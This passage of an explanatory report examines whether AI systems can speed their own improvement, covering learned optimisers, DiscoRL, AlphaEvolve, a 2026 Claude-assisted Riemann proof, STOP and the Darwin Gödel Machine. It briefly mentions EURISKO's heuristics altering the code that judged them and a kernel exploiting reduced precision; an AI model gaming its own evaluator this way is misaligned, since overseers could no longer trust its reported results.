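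For decades, outsiders could not run such a test because Lenat kept EURISKO's code private and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer found it in an archive of old Stanford files. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes the search, which began with some file names in Lenat's thesis. The archive also contained AM's code, and white-flame published a copy in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*.

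Another programmer soon got EURISKO running with almost no changes, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it on a modern computer. This confirms that the program runs, but not that it would reproduce the results Lenat reported. Repeating the *Traveller* work without anyone editing the heuristics each morning could show how far EURISKO gets by itself.

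## Experiments in which learning algorithms are themselves learned

EURISKO could write new heuristics, but Lenat still sorted the good ones from the bad each morning. In later experiments on meta-learning, a second program judges and adjusts the learning rules, and a better rule might help find the next one.

### Two levels of learning

Each experiment has two loops. In the inner loop, a learner trains on a task by following a rule. The outer loop changes that rule to improve the training.

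Suppose the inner task is to bring a number θ as close to zero as possible, and the loss (the measure of error) is θ². The gradient, or slope of the loss, is 2θ. The inner rule subtracts α times the gradient from θ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − 2α. If θ starts at 10, three steps give these results:

| Step size α | θ after 3 steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.12 | 26.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
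| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −17.28 | 299 |

An outer loop that tried these step sizes would settle on 0.5, which is perfect for this task. But if the loss were 4θ², a step size of 0.5 would multiply θ by −3 at each step and take it from 10 to −270 after three. Much of the research on learned learning rules is about this problem of transfer to new tasks.

A learned optimiser replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used the rule

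new weight = old weight + g(gradient, φ)

where g is the small network and φ stands for the numbers inside it. The network also has a memory of earlier gradients. It handles every weight separately, so one optimiser can train networks of different sizes. The outer loop adjusts φ to reduce the loss added up over a whole training run.

"Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" (2016) trained a neural network to act as the optimiser for a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. This learned optimiser beat Adam, the most common hand-designed optimiser, and several other standard rules, even though each rival had a tuned step size. It kept its lead when the digit network had twice as many units or an extra layer, but it stopped working well when the function that each unit applies to its input changed. Adam was used to train the learned optimiser, which therefore had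 no part in its own improvement.

### VeLO and the problem of transfer

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the transfer problem with scale. They trained an optimiser on a huge variety of small tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is a Google chip for AI). For each block of weights in the model being trained, VeLO uses a larger network to process summary information, such as the loss and how much of the run remains, and generate a tiny network with four units per hidden layer. The tiny network then updates the individual weights. The outer loop made many small random changes to VeLO's own weights and moved them in the directions that lowered the final loss.

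On all 83 test tasks, VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned step size. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. It also learned to increase its step sizes at the start of a run and reduce them towards the end, a schedule engineers often set by hand.

These 83 tasks resembled the ones VeLO was trained on. It did worse than competing optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

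In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four larger tasks from an independent benchmark. VeLO must be given the number of training steps in advance, and they found that this number effectively needed tuning. When they entered the number of steps that would fill the time allowed, VeLO reached the target training loss on a task about molecules but not on one about advertising clicks. When they entered three-quarters of that number, it reached the target on advertising clicks but not on molecules. VeLO had the lowest training loss on the molecules task, but on image recognition its loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam with default settings. They concluded that VeLO was neither consistently better nor faster.

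*PyLO* (2025) later reported more favorable results, finding VeLO competitive with Adam at training image models and a GPT-2 language model. That is still far short of being four times as fast, and most of VeLO's original advantage probably depended on the choice of tasks.

Learned optimisers have since transferred to larger tasks after much less training. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimiser for 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of images 8 pixels wide. The optimiser then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its training tasks, and compared well with a tuned version of Adam. VeLO took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours to train, though the chips differ. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes another optimiser that was trained on runs of 160 steps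 and worked on language models over 100,000 steps.

People brought about this saving. Had learned optimisers done so, it would be strong evidence for the feedback claim. Moudgil and colleagues left the step size to the user, rescaled the optimiser's output and borrowed a technique from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trained their optimisers to imitate a hand-designed one before trying to surpass it, and restarted practice runs near the points where training tended to fail. Their best optimiser beat Muon on language models with up to 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Their outer loop used AdamW, a variant of Adam.

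### Optimisers that trained one another

Unlike most discoveries, a learned optimiser can be used to train its own successors, because the outer loop also needs an optimiser. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) first used Adam to train an optimiser on about 6,000 tasks. They then used that optimiser in place of Adam to train new optimisers from scratch. They compared this to a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, becoming complete enough to compile itself.

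On this task, the learned optimiser performed about as well as Adam, a hand-designed optimiser, for 10,000 steps, and then its results got worse. It had been trained only on runs of that length. It could therefore replace Adam, but it did not speed up the next round of discovery.

Four months later, the same group removed the hand-designed optimiser altogether. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, set up the experiment as follows:

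1. They created ten learned optimisers with random numbers inside, so none of them knew how to train anything.
2. Each optimiser practised on a wide range of tasks, while an optimiser drawn from the same ten adjusted its numbers to improve it.
3. About every three hours, a program compared two optimisers on 100 tasks. It kept the better one's numbers and also its choice of trainer.
4. Half of the time, the program then switched to a different trainer from the group. Occasionally it also changed the length of the practice segments.

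The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores. At first the optimisers learned slowly or their training became unstable, because their trainers were no better than they were. After several days they performed about as well as Adam with one step size for every task. By then they were also better trainers, which sped up their own training. They eventually outperformed Adam even when its step size was tuned separately for each task, but only on the kinds of task they had been trained on.

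This is a positive feedback loop, and it started from scratch. Its strength is harder to judge, because Metz and colleagues showed the acceleration in graphs but did not say how many times faster training became or whether progress had levelled off by the tenth day. Ordinary training runs can also start slowly and then speed up, so some of the acceleration might have happened without self-training. A useful control would restart the experiment from, say, the fifth day with the trainers frozen at that day's level. The gap between that run and the original would measure the effect of the feedback.

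The loop's gains probably shrink as it goes on. An optimiser that goes from useless to as good as Adam makes training possible, whereas one that is already better than Adam may have only a few percentage points left to gain on the same tasks. People had also fixed the tasks, the structure of the optimisers and the procedure for comparing them. The experiment is good evidence that self-training can catch up with a known method, but weak evidence that it can keep accelerating beyond it.

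The VeLO project included a test at much larger scale. VeLO matched or beat Adam at training most of the simple optimisers that Metz and colleagues tried. They then used VeLO to train a new copy of itself on about 4,000 machines. The copy improved at first, but training became unstable after 500 steps. VeLO did keep improving an optimiser with the older, simpler design from 2020. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach".

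VeLO was better than its predecessors at training ordinary models but could not train a successor as complicated as itself. Contrary to the assumption in Chalmers's proportionality thesis, these two abilities did not increase together, perhaps because the more powerful design was also harder to train.

### Networks that change their own weights

In these experiments, the trainer and the trainee are separate networks at any given moment. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed combining them in a self-referential network, which uses some of its output to change its own weights, including the weights that produce the changes. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning, but note that its generality makes the learning rules very difficult to train.

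In 2022, Kazuki Irie, Schmidhuber and colleagues built a modern version of a network that rewrites its own weights as it processes each input. It learned to classify new kinds of image from a few examples and to play simple video games. Gradient descent, a hand-designed method, set its initial weights. In the same year, Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber removed this use of gradient descent. They kept a collection of self-modifying networks and gave more computing time to those that scored better. Some of the networks learned to solve small control problems and improved the way they modified themselves. This is a very pure form of recursive self-improvement, but the problems were tiny and people still chose how the networks were scored.

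### Rules and designs that people can read

Other experiments search for a learning algorithm written as a short program instead of one encoded in a network's weights. In 2020, a Google team developed AutoML-Zero, which started with empty programs and changed them at random by adding, removing or altering basic mathematical operations. Programs that learned better on small image tasks had more descendants. The search eventually produced a two-layer neural network that learned by gradient descent, then added refinements that researchers already knew. Like BACON, AutoML-Zero mostly rediscovered known results, but it had far less help from its starting concepts.

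A related search produced a longer program that the researchers simplified by hand into Lion, an optimiser that people have since used to train large models. Lion mixes the latest gradient with a running average of earlier ones and keeps only the sign of the result, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount (apart from a small pull towards zero). It needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two.

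*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, points out that a compact rule like Lion is easier to analyse than a learned network, but warns that a rule found on small models may not suit full-scale training. Lion supports the feedback claim insofar as it makes AI cheaper to train. It could speed up the search for the next optimiser only by shortening the many small training runs used to compare candidates, because the search would still need about as many runs.

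Neural architecture search applies the same method to the structure of a network, such as the number of layers and how they connect. Metz and colleagues write that it originally needed hundreds of chips and that later methods needed several orders of magnitude less computation. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a random search that dropped poor candidates early did at least as well as a leading method on two standard benchmarks.

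Random search can do well when people have already narrowed the options to mostly good designs. If one design in 20 is nearly as good as the best, 60 random picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of these. Making the searcher more intelligent will then hardly speed up discovery, which weakens any feedback. Wolfram raised the same issue about AM when he asked how much the search itself contributed.

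### DiscoRL

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. A reinforcement learning rule specifies what the learner, called an agent, should predict and how it should change its behaviour. In most hand-designed rules, agents predict future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an outer loop that discovered both parts of a rule in toy environments. The resulting rule had some success on Atari video games. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes a narrower search, limited to a family of rules that researchers had already proved would keep improving an agent.

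DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, is a much larger version of the 2020 experiment. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, summarise the work, which they published in *Nature*. It has four steps:

1. An agent plays a game. Besides the probabilities of its next actions, it outputs a list of predictions that have no fixed meaning at first.
2. A "meta-network" takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards.
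3. The agent adjusts its weights to get closer to these targets.
4. The outer loop measures how well the agent then plays, calculates how each number in the meta-network contributed to this, and adjusts those numbers.

A large population of agents, each in its own environment, shared one meta-network. The meta-network started out random, so its first targets were useless. By the end, the agents' predictions, some of which anticipated large rewards, had acquired a meaning that nobody had assigned.

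Oh and colleagues trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. Codesota's *Disco57* gives its Atari score as 1,386, fifth among the 12 systems listed, on a scale where random play usually counts as 0 and a human player as 100. Because Disco57 had learned from those same games, the score is a poor measure of transfer to other games. The researchers therefore tried the rule on two other collections of games, then added those to the training set to produce Disco103. They tested both versions on three further games, including the puzzle game Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several benchmarks and improved as they added environments and experience.

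Discovering a single learning rule took a lot of computation. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, notes that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 needed roughly 34 billion steps of play.

Gaspard also compared Disco103 with DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm from 2015, on six games, and Disco103 did better on two. In *Qbert*, for example, it averaged 874 points to DQN's 409, but in a lunar landing game it averaged 94 to DQN's 188. The agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and had only 4 million steps to learn, so the comparison tested whether the rule works under unfamiliar conditions.

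Comparisons like these also depend on tuning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103, a learned rule, with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for groups of agents. Tuning two settings raised MAPPO's scores on two tasks by about 0.06 and 0.12, but raised Disco103's by less than 0.02. The larger of MAPPO's gains is uncertain, but testing both algorithms at their default settings could favor Disco103.

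DiscoRL did not speed up its own discovery. Disco103's advantages came from a wider range of games, and DeepMind's researchers did not use Disco57 to find it. The rule determines how game-playing agents learn, while the researchers used a method of their own to improve the meta-network. DiscoRL could still contribute to AI self-improvement indirectly, because AI companies use reinforcement learning to train language models, and some of those models help with AI research. But it would have to work for training language models, which are very different from agents that play Atari.

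Another outside input is the supply of games. Gaspard tried to replace games designed by people with 16 artificial ones, whose rules came from random neural networks. Agents trained with the resulting learning rule did better than agents trained with its untrained version on all 26 test games, including ten it had not learned from. They did worse than DQN on all six games designed by people. The discovery run took about 616 GPU-hours, so more computing might narrow the gap. Gaspard still relied on human design, using a hand-designed algorithm to select games in which learning was possible and Adam to adjust the meta-network.

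### Learning rules written by language models

A language model can also propose a learning rule directly, as code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to evolve programs, found a new learning algorithm for games with hidden information, such as poker. The algorithm, VAD-CFR, beat the best earlier methods. It could contribute to a feedback loop only if something like it also improved the training of language models.

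It is not yet clear which way of finding such rules works best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote that comparisons between the approaches were severely lacking.

*DiscoGen* (2026) describes a program that generates tasks for systems that discover learning algorithms. It also adds another level of learning, in which a separate system improves the prompt (written instructions) given to the discovering system. One prompt it produced was for a task with two Atari games for practice and others held back for testing. The prompt recommends changing the size of the network first, and warns against improving performance on one practice game at the expense of the other, because the most balanced algorithms had done best on the test games. This is advice about how to make discoveries, much like EURISKO's rule against replacing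 "and" with "or". But the advice is for the system that writes learning algorithms, and following it would not make the prompt-improving system better at improving prompts.

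## Experiments in which language models search for better programs and proofs

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the learning algorithm VAD-CFR, can search for any kind of program that a computer can run and score. Its language model was trained on a large amount of human code, so its changes to programs are more likely to make sense than EURISKO's were.

DeepMind's earlier systems for finding algorithms used reinforcement learning and were more specialised. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. AlphaDev (2023) looked for shorter sequences of machine instructions, and a standard C++ library adopted its routines for sorting short lists.

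### The search loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which a language model writes the candidate programs. Google DeepMind (2023) described FunSearch's results as the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with a language model. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, with no three chosen points in a line (counting lines that wrap around at the edges). The previous record was 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that produces 512.

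Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that uses the same basic loop:

1. People supply an evaluator and a starting program, which can be very crude.
2. The system picks a fairly good program from its store, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, often with easy tests first so that bad candidates drop out early.
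5. The new program and its score go into the store, and the loop returns to step 2. The store keeps some unusual programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this to natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations.

FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals. A larger language model did not improve FunSearch's results, but AlphaEvolve did worse when the researchers restricted it to a small one. This difference bears on the feedback claim because a feedback loop can strengthen only if better models are also better at searching.

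### Records in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also improved 14 methods for multiplying matrices of particular sizes.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 | 48 |
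| Multiplications needed for a 4 × 5 matrix and a 5 × 6 matrix | 93 | 90 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and it can be applied to larger matrices by dividing them into blocks. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. AlphaEvolve's later method takes 48 and was the first improvement on Strassen's for complex numbers in 56 years.

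Most of the advances are small. In the overlap problem, for example, the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs as few times as possible. For large n, mathematicians already knew that this minimum was between 0.379005n and 0.380927n. AlphaEvolve narrowed that range by less than 0.2%.

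In many runs, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer instead of evolving the answer directly. Each new program started from the best answer so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Early programs made large gains from crude starting points, and later ones were better at fine-tuning. AlphaEvolve was therefore improving search programs, but each program worked on a single problem, and the language model that wrote them did not change.

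Accounts differ on how much help people gave AlphaEvolve. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested many of the problems and advised on how to set them up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. But *How much has discovery accelerated?*, from METR, quotes a DeepMind paper's claim that AlphaEvolve can study large classes of problems without extensive expert supervision for each one. Both accounts could be true if most of the work goes into building the first good evaluator for a family of problems, which later problems can reuse.

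### A faster kernel for Gemini

AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and Google has used it to train those models faster. A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy operation on an AI chip. Large matrices don't fit into the chip's fastest memory, so a multiplication kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size. The researchers gave it half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers used and tested the rule on the rest. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with the engineers' own, and this speedup cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

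These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast finishes in 81% of the time, a saving of 19%, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take about 70 independent savings of 1%, since 0.99^70 is just under half.

The gain is also small compared with ordinary progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, which is about 1% every three days.

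The labour saved may matter more. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning such a kernel used to take engineers several months and now takes days of automated experiments, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier figure as weeks. But a faster kernel helps AlphaEvolve only after Google has used it to train another Gemini, and Novikov and colleagues say this loop takes months.

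AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power, which would otherwise sit idle. It made a kernel for attention, a core operation in language models, 32% faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a chip design, though a later stage of the design software found the same waste independently.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool in designing the company's AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of Klarna's largest models. Klarna's gain was far larger than Gemini's, probably because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from their code. If so, a search like this can deliver a large gain once, but later gains on the same code will be much smaller.

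### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve's store of programs improves during a search, but its language model stays the same. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) also trained the model while it searched. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 512 candidates, and reinforcement learning then made it more likely to write candidates like the best ones. A run cost about $500.

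Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. Suppose one model always scores 10, while another scores 15 once in ten tries and 0 otherwise. The second model's average is only 1.5, but it is the one that would break a record of 12. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore trained the model to raise

log(average of e^(βR)),

where R is the score of an attempt and β sets how much the best attempts count. With β at 1, this formula gives the steady model 10 and the erratic one 12.7.

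They tested the parts of their method on a kernel for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins:

| Method | Fastest kernel found (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| 25,600 separate attempts, no training | 5,352 |
| Training, but every attempt starts from scratch | 5,274 |
| Attempts build on earlier ones, no training | 2,061 |
| Attempts build on earlier ones, with training | 1,203 |
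| Best human entry in a competition | 1,371 |

Training alone hardly helped, but it cut the time by a further 42% once attempts could build on earlier ones. These results come from one task, and the researchers note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

The full method lowered the bound in the overlap problem to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. But 25,600 separate attempts by the untrained model reached 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve, so part of the gain came from the model and the number of attempts. The method failed to beat the record on a second kernel and on one of two inequalities. It also needs a graded score, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which failed attempts were closer to succeeding.

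*How much has discovery accelerated?* calls it puzzling that such a cheap method had not visibly sped up progress on public optimisation records by August 2026. One possible reason is that changing the model was not essential. In October, *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compared changing the model with leaving it unchanged and giving it a growing file of lessons from earlier attempts. On five mathematical tasks, the file led to better scores in every setting tested. With a small model, this approach also used about 83% less computation.

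In the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the model gets better at discovery during each run, which creates a feedback loop. But the training is designed to find a single solution, and each new problem starts from the original model, so the improvement doesn't build up from one discovery to the next.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A proof checker is the strictest kind of evaluator, and it made possible the best-known AI discovery of autumn 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all but some well-understood zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. This implies that prime numbers follow their expected distribution very closely.

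An earlier attempt by Anthropic's model, Claude, had little mathematical guidance. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that a staff member who is not a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that the first run failed and that employees then encouraged Claude to "believe in yourself". Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (helper copies of itself). It did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

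The full proof had more human direction. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human yet fully understands the proof.

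The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody needs to read in full because a computer checks every step. Several independently written checkers also accepted it, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to have let an error through. Anthropic notes in an article on Fermat's Last Theorem that people can need months or years to understand a new result well enough to trust it.

People still have to check that the statement at the top of the file is the right one. Here, members of the Lean community compared it with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and certified the proof within a day.

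A proof checker such as Lean is also much harder to fool than a score. Writing a proof cannot change Lean's rules, whereas EURISKO's heuristics could change the code that judged them. Speed tests leave more room for error. The organisers of the kernel competition noted that the winning program by Yuksekgonul and colleagues stores some numbers at reduced precision, which the rules allowed but which could cause errors in full-scale use.

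### Why a better exponent may not make AI faster

Some of the other discoveries of autumn 2026 were algorithms, improved mainly in that their running time grows more slowly as problems get larger. They may not save any time on problems of practical size, so they are not necessarily more useful for building AI than the discoveries that were not algorithms.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the time needed grows essentially as n². *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. It also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

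On a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would cut the running time by about 1% if each step took as long as before. Halving the time would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. If the new method has even slightly more overhead, the old one is faster on every list that anyone could store.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. It held that the number of steps needed to solve the problem grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core of the method with no human input. Still, if the exponent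 were n/log₂ n, for example, a thousand switches could take 2^100 steps, or tens of thousands of years on the fastest supercomputer.

The gain for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, looks more practical. The standard method takes about n log n operations. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved about n√(log n) are enough, and that no method of the same general type can do better. For a signal with a million points, the new method would need 4.5 times fewer operations if both methods had the same constant factors, but they may not. More importantly, training a language model consists mainly of matrix multiplications, not Fourier transforms.

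Matrix multiplication shows how much theory and practice can differ. Between 1969 and 2024, mathematicians lowered the best known exponent from 2.81 to 2.37. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, so if constant factors are ignored, the 2024 method multiplies two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices in less than 1/300 as many steps. Yet the record kernels of Yuksekgonul and colleagues pass their multiplications to a standard library routine that takes on the order of n³ steps for n × n matrices. The methods with the lowest exponents have enormous constant factors, and chip designers have built their hardware around the schoolbook method. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up likewise came from better tiling and left the multiplication method unchanged.

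### Whether one discovery speeds up the next

AI has now proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for generations, at least in fields where a machine can check the result. The evidence that AI can make discoveries therefore goes beyond small records such as one extra sphere.

The feedback claim is also true, since AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model and has reduced the time needed to train its own. But the effect of faster training is weak. Saving 1% of training time lets Google train the next Gemini with about 1% more computation, which would hardly change how well AlphaEvolve searches. If this were the only route, the feedback would become negligible almost immediately.

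A stronger route would be to train the next model on what the search finds. Novikov and colleagues suggest this as a natural next step that would probably improve AlphaEvolve too, but they did not test it. Proofs that Lean has accepted could also serve as training data, with little risk of errors. The gain from each round could then be far more than 1%, depending on how much a model learns from its predecessor's discoveries.

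It would also depend on how long ideas take to test, because only part of AI research can be checked quickly and automatically. A chip can run one of the kernels in about a thousandth of a second, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues could make 25,600 attempts. If each attempt were a new training method that took one machine a day to test, the same search would take 70 years. Researchers can shorten the tests by using small models, but VeLO's failures on larger models show that a method that does best in small tests may not work at full scale.

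## Experiments with systems that modify or train themselves

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but in other experiments the system improves itself. Some of these systems rewrite their scaffold (the code around a language model), and others retrain the model. Rewriting the scaffold takes less compute, but the unchanged model limits how much the system can improve.

### A program improver applied to itself

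Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, it can work on its own code:

new improver = old improver(old improver's code, score for improvers, language model)

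An improver's score is the average score of the programs it produces for another task. The main task was to find a hidden pattern in ten-bit strings. Each string had a label showing whether the bits in certain unknown positions contained an odd number of 1s, but some labels were wrong.

With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on fresh examples rose over three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 often generated a strategy of keeping a list of the best attempts and extending each one. This strategy resembles Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold published after GPT-4's training data ended.

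Zelikman and colleagues then took a good improver from the fourth round and tried it on five new tasks:

| Task | Score with the original improver | Score with the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two so that the parts share as many links as possible | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The hidden-pattern task with no wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A puzzle about strings from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
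| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improver had become better at improving short programs that could be scored quickly and automatically, including programs for tasks it had not practised on. But when Zelikman and colleagues used two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell from round to round. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. A weak model can damage the improver, which then makes the next round worse.

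Zelikman and colleagues also caution that an improver that does better on other tasks may not be better at improving itself. The table shows only performance on other tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a programming agent that edits its own code. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that a change is beneficial, it tests each change on programming tasks. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Each round works as follows:

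1. The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only the original.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that this agent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The agent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

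The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is its score and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that scores 50% and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker but unexplored agent.

After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, had risen from 20% to 50%, about the same as the best openly available agent whose results SWE-bench's organisers had checked. Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might make, such as editing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and having a language model choose between them. The run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in language-model fees. The system made two agents at a time,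 and each pair took roughly eight hours.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot, a second set of tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
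| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On SWE-bench, the score rose by 19 points even when the original agent made all the edits, so self-modification accounts for about 11 of the 30 points gained. The archive mattered more, because without it the system could not return to an earlier agent after a bad edit, and the worse agent had to make the next one. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the 10-point advantage over the version without self-modification, though repeated runs of that version would make the comparison more reliable.

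Part of the gain was specific to the tasks used in the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the original 14.2%, a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 on the search tasks.

The new scaffolds also varied in how well they worked with other models. The one developed on SWE-bench raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the one developed on Polyglot raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original agent took the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a larger gain than 80 rounds of self-modification had produced. Some scaffold improvements probably make up for weaknesses that a better model doesn't have.

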